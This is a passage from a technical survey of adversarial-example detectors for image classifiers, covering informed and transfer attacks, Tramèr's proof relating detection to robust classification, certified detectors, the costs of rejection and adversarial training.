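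The test was also fairly mild. It subtracted the detector's score from the main objective with a fixed weight of 0.1, which risks the waste that Bryniarski and colleagues described. The informed attack also probably wasn't working properly. When the target was ALBEF's merged image and text layers, the dimensionality score rose from 0.74 under the fixed attack to 0.90 under the informed one, but an attacker who knows the detector should not do worse than one who doesn't. The informed tests on ALBEF used smaller reference batches, which may account for part of the rise. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tried an attack that alternates between the two goals, and again described the detector as robust.

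Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify, their detector that carries over to new classifiers, only against informed attacks. They ran four attacks on three sets of small images, with a budget of 8 levels and between 1 and 100 steps. GraphRectify's average area under the curve was 0.88, the best result against informed attacks among these 2026 detectors. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier re-evaluations because it averages over attacks, including a one-step attack that should be the weakest, instead of keeping the worst result for each image. All four attacks also add a classifier term to a detector term, so they too can waste their budget.

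GraphRectify corrects the new classifier's activations using those of the old classifier, and during training it blocks gradients from passing through the old one. If the attacks used the same code without removing that block, their gradients left out part of how the detector responds to a changed pixel. Testing with an attack that follows the full gradient, and with one that alternates between goals, would show how much of the 0.88 is due to the detector rather than to weak attacks.

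### How much a real attacker knows

Some designers, including Metzen and colleagues, have objected that full knowledge of the detector is too much to assume of an attacker. Carlini and Wagner tested this objection by giving the attacker a substitute detector with the same design, trained on different data.

In the test of the classifier with an extra "adversarial" label, the attacker and defender each trained a copy on a separate part of the MNIST training set. Attacks made on the attacker's copy fooled the defender's 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3. The same procedure succeeded equally often against undefended classifiers, with an average distortion of 5.1. An attacker with full access to the parameters needed a distortion of only about 2, so hiding them made the attack much harder, but it did so with or without the detector. A distortion of 5 is large enough to make a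 digit hard to read.

The attacker on the network that reads activations had access to the real classifier but not the detector. Small changes that fooled one copy of the detector fooled the other 84% of the time, and increasing the distortion by 28% raised this to 98%. Against kernel density on MNIST, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge. Against dropout uncertainty on MNIST, attacks transferred 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion. Keeping the dropout detector secret adds little protection because even a fully informed attacker can't predict which units dropout will switch off.

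These attackers still knew the detector's design and training method, and had data of similar quality. He and colleagues measured what happens when the attacker prepares for the wrong type of detector. On CIFAR-10, 43% of the images that evaded a network reading pixels also evaded one reading activations, and 51% of those that evaded the activation network also evaded the pixel network. Images made to evade the kernel density detector got past the pixel network only 21% of the time and the activation network only 18% of the time. More than 90% of the images made to evade either network also got past the kernel density detector, but that detector hardly works on CIFAR-10.

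The objection has some force, because keeping the type of detector secret could stop many attacks that would otherwise succeed, at least on the first try. Tramèr and colleagues also note that transferred attacks often succeed less than half the time, even between networks with the same design, because networks trained from different random starting weights can differ considerably inside. Failed transfer attacks are therefore poor evidence that a detector is strong.

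Athalye and colleagues argue that a realistic test should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and send inputs to the network. A designer who wants credit for keeping the parameters secret can report results against both this attacker and one with full knowledge. The full-knowledge results show how much protection would remain if the parameters later leaked.

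## Checking a detection claim against what robust classifiers achieve

Building a good informed attack on a detector takes skill and time. Tramèr found a quicker check that uses only published figures to compare the detector with the best robust classifiers, which researchers have tested for longer and more thoroughly than detectors.

Tramèr introduces the idea with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4 levels out of 255. The second is that a defence that can reject inputs has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8 levels. Most experts would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifiers of the time reached about 79% at 4 levels. The second is harder to judge, because rejecting an altered image seems easier than classifying it, but the budget is twice as large. Tramèr proved that the two claims are equivalent,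 apart from the amount of computation needed.

### Detecting two errors but correcting only one

The proof uses an idea from error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver gets a mixture such as 011 and knows there was an error. Three flips go unnoticed because they turn one valid message into the other. The code therefore detects up to two errors.

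The receiver can also try to repair the message by choosing the closest valid one. It reads 011 as 1, because 011 is one flip from 111 and two flips from 000. This is right if noise flipped one bit but wrong if it flipped two, so the code can correct only one error even though it can detect two.

In Tramèr's version, ordinary images take the place of valid messages, and adversarial changes take the place of noise. Rejecting an image corresponds to detecting an error, and giving an altered image its true label corresponds to correcting one.

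### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a system that can reject inputs has a certain robust accuracy with detection at distance ε. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects anything and has at least the same robust accuracy at distance ε/2. The new classifier handles an input in three steps:

1. Run the original system. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
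3. If there is no such image, guess.

The original system succeeds on an ordinary image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. If an attacker moves such an image by at most ε/2, to x̂, and the system accepts x̂, then the system labels x̂ correctly, because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the system rejects x̂, the search looks for an accepted image x′ within ε/2 of x̂. It must find one, because x itself is close enough and the system accepts it. The search may return some other image, but the triangle inequality limits how far that image can be from x:

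d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so its label for x′ is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image for which the original system was robust at ε. Its accuracy on unaltered images is at least as high, because it uses the original system's label whenever that system accepts the image.

A made-up example with a single number in place of an image shows why the distance has to be halved. The original is a cat at position 0, and ε is 8. The system answers "cat" up to position 3, rejects everything between 3 and 9, and answers "dog" from 9 on. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, the search covers positions 0 to 8 and can find only the label "cat". If the attacker moves it to 6, the search covers 2 to 10 and could return either label.

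Nobody could run this search exhaustively on real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with ε/2 equal to 4 levels, each can take up to nine settings, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷² images to check. A gradient-based search would be faster but could miss the accepted images. The construction needs no extra training data because it uses the trained detector unchanged.

Some known limits on classifiers therefore also apply to detectors. If no classifier trained on a given amount of data can reach a certain robust accuracy at distance ε, even with unlimited computation, then no detector trained on the same data can reach that accuracy at distance 2ε.

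### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, Tramèr builds a detector that is robust at ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector searches within ε/2 of the input for an image that the classifier labels differently. It rejects the input if it finds one, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε, to x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x̂. One of those images is the midpoint between x and x̂, which is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier wasn't robust on x at ε/2. The argument works only for distances where midpoints exist, such as L2 and L∞.

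This detector rejects many ordinary images because it cannot accept anything within ε/2 of a decision boundary. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8 levels. If those figures are accurate, the detector made from it would have 73.71% robust accuracy with detection at 16 levels, but it would also reject about 20% of unaltered images that the network labels correctly.

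### The check in numbers

To use the theorem, a reader first has to work out what robust accuracy with detection the published figures imply. Many papers give only error rates, but these are enough for a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − clean error − false alarm rate − miss rate

Clean error is the share of unaltered images the classifier gets wrong, and the miss rate is the share of adversarial images the detector accepts. The sum can count an image twice, for example if the classifier mislabels it and the detector rejects it, so the implied accuracy may be higher than the bound.

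Raghuram and colleagues tested their nearest-neighbour detector on CIFAR-10 with an informed attack at L2 distances up to 4. The classifier had a clean error of 5%. At a threshold that gave 20% false alarms, the detector missed at most 19% of adversarial images. This implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%. By the theorem, this would give a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

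Tramèr concluded the attack was probably much weaker than the best possible one. It altered the image so that its neighbours, counted over all the layers together, would come from a wrong class. The target was always the classifier's second-choice label, and the attacker might not know the detector's threshold or which layers it used.

The same detector's MNIST results were even less believable. Raghuram and colleagues reported that it missed at most 5% of attacks, again with 20% false alarms, at L2 distances up to 8.9. That distance is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could change the digit itself, and no detector could do better than chance.

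Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors whose papers gave enough figures, which ruled out papers that reported only an area under the ROC curve. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. The table shows ten of the detectors, including those by Miller, Jha, Yu and their colleagues. The last column is for classifiers at half the detector's distance.

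| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8 levels | 66% | 79% |
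| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20 levels | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10 levels | 76% | 30% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 2 levels | 30% | 55% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26 levels | 7% | 5% |

The exceptions are the detectors of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann and of Jha and colleagues. Two others, by Feinman and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, exceeded the best classifiers only narrowly. But passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works, because Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's detector passed and a better-informed attack still got every adversarial image past it.

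Most of the 14 sets of results came from fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated them as estimates of the worst case. This is fair when a paper presents its detector as a defence. A designer who says only that a detector catches certain fixed attacks is making a weaker claim, which isn't implausible.

### Repeating the check with current figures

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey. RobustBench tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a more effective attack. Its highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8 levels is the 73.71% mentioned above. The network with that score dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place.

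Some older detection results still imply classifiers more robust than the RobustBench leader. Lee and colleagues' figures imply 81% robust accuracy at 10 levels, which is higher than the leader's robust accuracy at 8. The figures for Ma and Liu's detector, also in the survey, imply 96% on CIFAR-10 at 2 levels, which is higher than the leader's 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) proposed a more recent detector in *A Few Large Shifts*. They expected an adversarial change to grow suddenly at a few of the network's layers, while harmless changes grow more evenly. One part of the detector reconstructs the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer, and looks for large errors concentrated in a few places. The other part transforms the image slightly and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the activations. Both parts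 train only on ordinary images.

Yun and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against an informed attack at 8 levels, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The system withstood the attack on only 21% to 23% of images with an ordinary classifier, but on more than 93% with an adversarially trained one.

That 93% isn't directly comparable with the 73.71% on RobustBench, because Yun and colleagues counted only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, and they did not subtract false alarms. Suppose the adversarially trained classifier labels 86 of 100 unaltered images correctly, about what a small network of this kind achieves on RobustBench. The system then withstands the attack on about 80 images (93% of 86). Subtracting up to 5 false alarms leaves at least 75% of the 100.

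By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 4 levels. RobustBench doesn't report accuracy at 4 levels, but its leading classifier scores 73.71% at 8 levels and must score at least that at 4, because every change of up to 4 levels is also allowed at 8. It probably scores much higher at 4, since a 2021 training method by Rebuffi and colleagues produced classifiers with about 64% at 8 levels and 79% at 4. For a small network, 75% would be very good but not a breakthrough. The result for the ordinary classifier isn't suspicious either, because it is far below what robust classifiers achieve.

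The arithmetic does suggest testing the detector further with the adversarially trained network. An attacker can overturn about 39% of the correct answers from a small adversarially trained network on the leaderboard, which has 86% clean accuracy and 52% robust accuracy. If Yun and colleagues' network is similar, their detector must have stopped about five-sixths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With the ordinary classifier, it stopped less than a quarter of such attacks.

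Part of this difference may be real, because an attacker has less room to both fool the classifier and evade the detector when the classifier is already hard to fool. Yun and colleagues also measured a strong conflict between these two goals on their ordinary network. For 99.8% of the images they examined, the direction that best fooled the classifier tended to raise one of the detector's two scores. But the attack may also have been too weak for the network that was harder to fool, and Yun and colleagues leave restarts and stronger informed attacks to future work.

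Other recent results don't need this scrutiny, because they are too modest to imply a surprisingly robust classifier. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), more than half of the successful adversarial examples from informed attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the detector, and for one L2 attack about 96% did.

### What the check cannot settle

The classifier in the theorem may need an enormous amount of computation, so an implausible detection result is suspicious only if more computation alone is unlikely to make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr says that nobody knows whether it would, but gives reasons to doubt it. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one artificial classification task, a more robust classifier requires more data, however much computation is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the networks have enough capacity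 to fit them. Their robust accuracy drops on new images, which suggests a shortage of data.

The classifier in the theorem also does its extra computation only at inference time. That computation cannot be used to train a better network, so it is less likely to produce a large gain.

The theorem holds the amount of data fixed, so a fair comparison should too. Tramèr compared the CIFAR-10 detectors with classifiers trained without outside data. The leading classifier on RobustBench used 300 million additional synthetic images, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet by training on about a billion images. If a detector trained on 50,000 images does slightly worse than a classifier trained on that much more data, its results may still be implausible.

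The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. This excludes adversarial patches, where the attacker may change a block of adjacent pixels by any amount. People usually measure a patch by the number of pixels it covers. Suppose one 5 by 5 patch changes the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and another changes the bottom right corner. Each covers 25 pixels, but a single rectangular patch that made both changes would have to cover all 1,024. Two small changes can therefore combine into one much larger than their sum, so the argument about x, x̂ and x′ fails.

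An implausible result can still be true, because the designer may have found a much better way to make classifiers robust without noticing. Tramèr thinks anyone who reports such a result should openly state this implication and expect the scrutiny that a breakthrough would get. He compares leaving it out to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described for doubtful mathematical proofs, where the method seems to give something much stronger than the stated result and the authors never discuss it.

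### Certified detectors

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can defeat the system on a given image, so their figures do not depend on the strength of any attack. A classifier by Zhang and colleagues had a certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 39% at a budget of 4 levels and 33% at 8 levels. A detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had a certified robust accuracy with detection of 37% at 8 levels and 32% at 16 levels.

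Tramèr takes this close match as support for the view that, with current methods, letting a defence reject inputs about doubles the distance at which it can be robust. The comparison is less informative for certified defences, because computation clearly can help with certification. With unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector also runs efficiently, which gives it a practical advantage over the one in the theorem.

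Like the detector Tramèr builds from a classifier, a certified detector can have a high false alarm rate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports detectors that caught every attack on MNIST at every budget tested. Their false alarm rate was under 3% at a budget of 0.2, about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. On ImageNet they caught at least 98.8% of attacks, and their false alarm rate stayed below 55% up to a budget of 1.0.

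A theorem about a detector is not always a certificate. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) round each pixel value up or down to a neighbouring prime number, using a secret key to choose the direction. On a scale of 0 to 100, for example, 38 becomes 37 or 41. The detector then compares an image's neighbours among the rounded images with its neighbours among the network's activations. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97% to 98% against most fixed attacks. On three sets of small images, its accuracy was 84% to 90% against informed attackers without the key.

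Kaul and colleagues prove that the scores of an ordinary image and its adversarial version differ, with high probability, by at least a margin τ, which is the largest of two calculated quantities and zero. If both quantities are negative, τ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, so an attacker can look for changes that make them negative. An unconditional proof that the detector works at distance ε would also prove, through Tramèr's construction, that a robust classifier exists at ε/2, which Kaul and colleagues do not claim.

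### What a doubled budget is worth, and what rejection costs

One reply to Tramèr is that doubling the budget is a real gain. Rebuffi and colleagues' classifiers had about 64% robust accuracy at 8 levels and about 79% at half that distance. If a practical detector could deliver the full factor of two, a system with detection could reach 79% at 8 levels.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows how much rejection can help in a favourable case. Suppose an attacker can move each image a distance of up to 8, and every image starts 6 away from the boundary between two classes. A classifier that cannot reject fails on every image, because the attacker can push each one across the boundary. If the system can reject anything within 2 of the boundary, the attacker can no longer cause a wrong answer. An image that has moved by less than 4 still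 gets its correct label. One that has moved between 4 and 8 is at most 2 past the boundary, so the system either labels it correctly or rejects it.

The system in this example still labels slightly altered images correctly and rejects only larger changes. But a system can also score well on robust accuracy with detection while rejecting almost anything that differs even slightly from the original. In a self-driving car, rejecting a slightly altered speed limit sign could mean calling for a human to take over, so an attacker could disrupt the car without causing a wrong answer.

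Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in CCAT, a method by Stutz and colleagues that trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial images and rejects low-confidence answers. On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, CCAT achieved 75.5% robust accuracy with detection and rejected only 1.8% of unaltered digits. But for 99.3% of the test digits, Chen and colleagues found a change of at most 0.02 that made CCAT reject the digit.

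They propose penalizing rejection according to the size of the change. In the simplest version, rejecting an image counts as a full error if the change is below a chosen share of the budget, and not as an error above it. If rejection counts as an error only for unaltered digits, CCAT fails on 24.5% of digits. If it also counts for changes of up to 5% of the budget, CCAT fails on 99.4%.

Chen and colleagues' own system is a practical version of Tramèr's detector made from a classifier. It runs a short attack on an adversarially trained network to look for an image near the input that gets a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. On CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, under a combination of informed attacks, its best version had 57% robust accuracy with detection, compared with 50% for a similar network that rejected low-confidence answers. The 57% stayed the same when rejecting inputs changed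 by up to a tenth of the budget was also counted as an error.

The gain is smaller than doubling the budget would give, mainly because the system searches only a small neighbourhood of the input. Tramèr's construction would search up to 4 levels from the input, but Chen and colleagues searched about 1.4, the distance at which the system rejected roughly 5% of the unaltered images that the network labels correctly. A wider search would stop more attacks but also reject more unaltered images.

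## Deciding whether to use an error signal at run time or in training

If a test could reveal when a classifier is about to make a mistake, the classifier's designers could run it during training, collect the inputs it flags and teach the classifier to handle them. In *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) used this idea to argue against run-time detectors. They reasoned that if a detector could accurately find error-inducing inputs at run time, designers would already have used it to improve the training. The errors left after training would then be ones that the detector can't find.

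The argument works well against a detector that overrides the classifier's output, but is much weaker against one that only rejects inputs, as most detectors do.

### What a detector picks up in a standard test

Echauz and colleagues also questioned what detectors were measuring in published tests. These tests usually compare ordinary images, nearly all of which the classifier gets right, with adversarial images, all of which it gets wrong. A score that tracks how difficult an input is for the classifier will separate the two sets even if it doesn't measure tampering. On this view, a detector should flag an ordinary mistake as readily as an attack, because intent can't be determined from pixel values.

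Some results fit the view that detectors measure how difficult an input is to classify. For example, Xu and colleagues' feature-squeezing detector flagged only 20% to 25% of the altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly. Other results don't fit, because the grey specks that attacks leave on the blank border of MNIST digits are unrelated to difficulty, and a long iterative attack can make a network more certain of its wrong answer than of its right answers on clean images. The view is most plausible for scores that depend on how close an input is to a decision boundary.

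A designer can compare the detector's alarm rate on the classifier's ordinary mistakes with its rate on adversarial images. If the two are about the same, the detector is probably measuring how hard an image is to classify. The test needs a classifier that makes enough mistakes. When Echauz and colleagues used an existing digit classifier only to tell 1s from other digits, it made two mistakes on 2,400 MNIST images, too few for this test.

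### The argument for two classes

The training argument has an exact form when there are two classes. Let r(x) be the chance that the classifier is wrong on input x. If r(x) is above one half, switching to the other label raises the chance of a correct answer by 2r(x) − 1.

Using this does not require knowing r(x) for each input. If a detector flags a share a of all inputs, and a share q of the flagged answers are wrong, reversing every flagged answer changes accuracy by a(2q − 1). For example, if the detector flags 10% of inputs and 70% of those answers are wrong, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. Any detector whose flags are right more than half the time can therefore improve the classifier immediately.

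A Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error, gives the more probable label for every input. Its r(x) is therefore never above one half, so no detector that sees only x can raise alarms that are right more than half the time.

This is a demanding standard when errors are rare. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, D the share of wrong answers the detector flags and F the share of right answers it flags, then q is above one half only when

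πD > (1 − π)F

If a classifier is wrong 7% of the time, a detector that catches 90% of the wrong answers must flag fewer than 6.8% of the right ones to flag more wrong answers than right ones. Many detectors that do well on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would not meet this limit.

Most classifiers output probabilities, and *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the argument for them. Suppose a model gives each input a probability p that the label is 1, and its loss is the squared error (y − p)², where y is the true label, 0 or 1. If p is correct, the average loss is p(1 − p), so the model can use p(1 − p) to estimate its own loss. The paper examines when a separate loss predictor, trained to forecast the loss on each input, can do better than this estimate.

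If the true probability is p*, the expected loss is

L = p(1 − p) + (p* − p)(1 − 2p)

Anyone who knows L can solve this for p*, unless p is one half. Suppose a model assigns each night-time photograph a 0.2 probability of showing a cat, but half of them do. The model's estimate of its own loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The actual average is 0.34, because the loss is 0.64 for each photograph with a cat and 0.04 for each one without. If a loss predictor has learned this average, we can use it to calculate the true probability, 0.2 + (0.34 − 0.16)/0.6 = 0.5. Changing the model's answer to 0.5 lowers its average loss on these photographs to 0.25.

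The general theorem uses a property called multicalibration. A model is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.2, 20% have the label 1, and likewise for every other probability. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each of many groups of inputs. Gollakota and colleagues show that if a loss predictor's mean squared error is α lower than that of the model's own estimate of its loss, the difference between the two estimates reveals a violation of multicalibration of size at least α/2. Earlier work had shown how to use such a violation to reduce the model's loss. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) extends the result to the right-or-wrong errors of a fixed classifier.

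The theorem bears on designs in which a second network predicts the classifier's errors from its activations. If, when training ends, that network predicts errors clearly better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier failed to use information that its layers had computed. Gollakota and colleagues suggest that the second network may still help during training by revealing regions where the classifier is miscalibrated.

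Their experiments used two tabular datasets, on credit defaults and bank marketing. Loss predictors had a clear advantage over poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, and almost none over well-calibrated ones, including small neural networks. But a model isn't necessarily good just because no loss predictor can beat it. A model that outputs 0.5 for every input always has a loss of 0.25, and it predicts that loss perfectly even though its output gives no information about the labels.

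### A detector that makes an optimal classifier worse

Echauz and colleagues use an example that can be worked out by hand to illustrate the danger of overruling a classifier. Each input has a score s, spread evenly between −10 and 10, and its true label is positive if s plus random noise is above zero. The noise comes from a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavy tails, so the chance of a positive label is 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

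The Bayes-optimal classifier answers "positive" when s is above zero and "negative" when it is below. Its chance of error at score s is

r(s) = 1/(1 + exp(|s|))

The classifier's probability of error is 50% at s = 0, 12% at s = 2 and 0.7% at s = 5. The average over all scores is (ln 2)/10, or 6.9%, so the classifier's accuracy is 93.1%.

Now suppose someone builds a detector for the classifier's errors and tunes it on a test set in which half the answers are wrong, as designers often do. The best detector for that set flags a score when it is more common among wrong answers than among right ones. The density of a score among wrong answers is proportional to r(s)/0.0693, and among right answers to (1 − r(s))/0.9307. The detector therefore flags s when

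(1 − r(s))/r(s) < 0.9307/0.0693 = 13.43

The left-hand side equals exp(|s|), so the detector flags every input whose score is within ln 13.43 = 2.597 of zero. The chance of error at that cutoff is 6.9%, the same as the average over all inputs, so the detector flags every input with an above-average chance of error.

By the usual measures, it is a good detector. It catches 90% of the wrong answers and flags 21% of the right ones, so it would be 84% accurate on a balanced test set. But when errors are as rare as they really are, only 24% of its alarms are right. Out of 10,000 inputs it flags 2,597. Reversing those answers corrects 621 errors and creates 1,976 new ones, and accuracy falls from 93.1% to 79.5%. (Echauz and colleagues give 0.79.)

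Tuning the detector to the true share of errors removes the problem. The chance that an answer is wrong is then r(s), which is never above one half, so the detector would never reverse an answer.

Echauz and colleagues found the same effect on MNIST with a classifier that tells 1s from other digits. They used adversarial digits to estimate where its errors concentrate, and reversed its answers for scores within 1.6 of the decision threshold. On 2,400 ordinary digits, the share of other digits mistaken for a 1 rose almost tenfold, though the original rate was so low that the absolute increase was small.

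### Rejecting is not reversing

Most detectors reject the input rather than reverse the answer. The system can then ask a person, use a slower method or do nothing. Rejecting a correct answer wastes some effort but doesn't produce a wrong one, so rejecting inputs can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false.

The standard rule for this goes back to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. Answering has an expected loss of r(x), so the system should reject x whenever r(x) is above c. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, point out that with two classes, rejection is worth considering only if c is below one half. Otherwise, answering is always at least as good, because the more probable label is wrong at most half the time.

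In the example, if a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, Chow's rule rejects an input with score s when 1/(1 + exp(|s|)) is above 0.1. This happens when s is within ln 9 = 2.197 of zero, which is true of 22% of inputs. The error rate on the remaining inputs is 1.35%, down from 6.9%. The table compares the options for 10,000 inputs. In the last row, the badly tuned detector from before rejects inputs instead of reversing answers.

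| Policy | Right | Wrong | Rejected | Total cost at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 9,307 | 693 | 0 | 693 |
| Reverse within 2.597 of zero | 7,952 | 2,048 | 0 | 2,048 |
| Reject within 2.197 of zero | 7,698 | 105 | 2,197 | 325 |
| Reject within 2.597 of zero | 7,331 | 72 | 2,597 | 332 |

The detector in this example tripled the number of errors when it reversed answers, but it halves the total loss when it rejects them instead, even though about three-quarters of the answers it rejects are right. Perfect training would not remove this benefit, because the classifier is already Bayes-optimal.

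The training argument still raises doubt about whether the detector needs to be a separate component. In the example, the chance of error follows directly from the classifier's score, so thresholding the classifier's confidence is enough. For ordinary errors in two-class classification, a separate detector is worth adding only if it predicts errors better than that confidence does. By Gollakota and colleagues' theorem, such a detector could also be used to improve the classifier.

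### Where the training argument stops

With more than two classes, knowing that an answer is wrong does not reveal the right one. Suppose a photograph has a 40% chance of showing a cat, 35% of showing a fox and 25% of showing a dog. The best answer is "cat", even though it is wrong 60% of the time. With ten labels, the best answer can be wrong up to 90% of the time. A detector's alarms can therefore be usually right even when the classifier cannot be improved.

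In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) study schemes that pay outsiders to find groups of inputs on which a model does badly. A submission has to include a rule that picks out the group and a second model that does better on it. The group alone isn't enough, because some inputs are hard for any model, such as photographs of covered faces in a face recognition task. They observe that a model is Bayes-optimal exactly when no such pair of rule and model exists, whatever the number of classes.

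If a submission also reduces error on held-out data, the organiser can use the new model for that group and the old one everywhere else. Overall error falls by the group's share of inputs times the improvement on that group. For example, cutting the error rate from 40% to 25% on a group that makes up 5% of inputs lowers the overall rate by 0.75 percentage points. A detector supplies only the rule for picking out the group. With two classes, the second model can give the opposite answer to the first, but with more classes someone still has to find a second model.

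The argument also depends on the detector having no information that the classifier lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network trained to read X-rays using data from several hospitals. A hospital using the network may also have a doctor's observations and the patient's history, and a check based on these could catch errors that no amount of training on X-rays alone would remove. The hospital could instead train a better model on this information too, but it might lack the computing power. A run-time check is a reasonable choice for someone who can't retrain the model.

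More computation can have a similar effect. A check may use a larger network than the classifier, or search around each input, as in Tramèr's construction of a robust classifier from a detector. In principle, the classifier could learn to perform the same computation only if it were large enough.

The last gap matters most for adversarial inputs. A classifier is Bayes-optimal only for a particular distribution of inputs, and under the definition Globus-Harris and colleagues use, it can give any answer on inputs that never occur in that distribution. An image with a faint pattern that no camera would produce may be such an input. A classifier could therefore be optimal for ordinary photographs and wrong on every image with the pattern. A detector that recognised the pattern would then catch real errors but would not help improve the classifier on ordinary photographs.

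An attacker can also change the error rate. In Echauz and colleagues' example, 6.9% of answers are wrong. If that share rose above about 19% and the spread of scores stayed the same, reversing the flagged answers would start to help, so they recommend doing this only during an attack campaign.

A designer who can recognise adversarial images can add them to the training data with their correct labels, which are known because each was made from a labelled image. But the retrained classifier may make different kinds of errors, which an attacker can then look for. Kurakin and colleagues' network, for example, learned to withstand one-step attacks but not iterative ones. Whether training on errors works therefore depends on how well the designer can find new errors as the classifier changes.

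### Adversarial training and what it costs

Modern adversarial training repeats the search throughout training. It looks for network weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over changes δ within the budget of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where f is the network with weights θ and L is its loss. The inner part finds the change to each training image that the current network handles worst, and the outer part adjusts the weights to handle it better. In practice, an iterative attack approximates the inner maximum.

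*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the network that leads RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8 levels. They ran a ten-step attack on the training images, which makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations in all. The resulting robust accuracy was about 3 points above the previous best.

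To see how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The formula describes only the training methods they used, so a better method could change this estimate.

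They also showed people images that had fooled their best network. In a small study, people's accuracy too seemed to level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. Such images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. A budget of 8 levels on small images is therefore already slightly too large for a fair test of a classifier, and the same problem applies to detectors.

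Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4 levels, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs. The CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points when Bunzel counted only robust networks matched with an ordinary network of the same design.

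The ten most robust networks for CIFAR-10 do better, averaging 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images, though the best ordinary network reached 99.5%. Bunzel also found two robust networks that each outperformed their matched ordinary network by 0.4 percentage points, so some loss of accuracy is typical but may not be inevitable.

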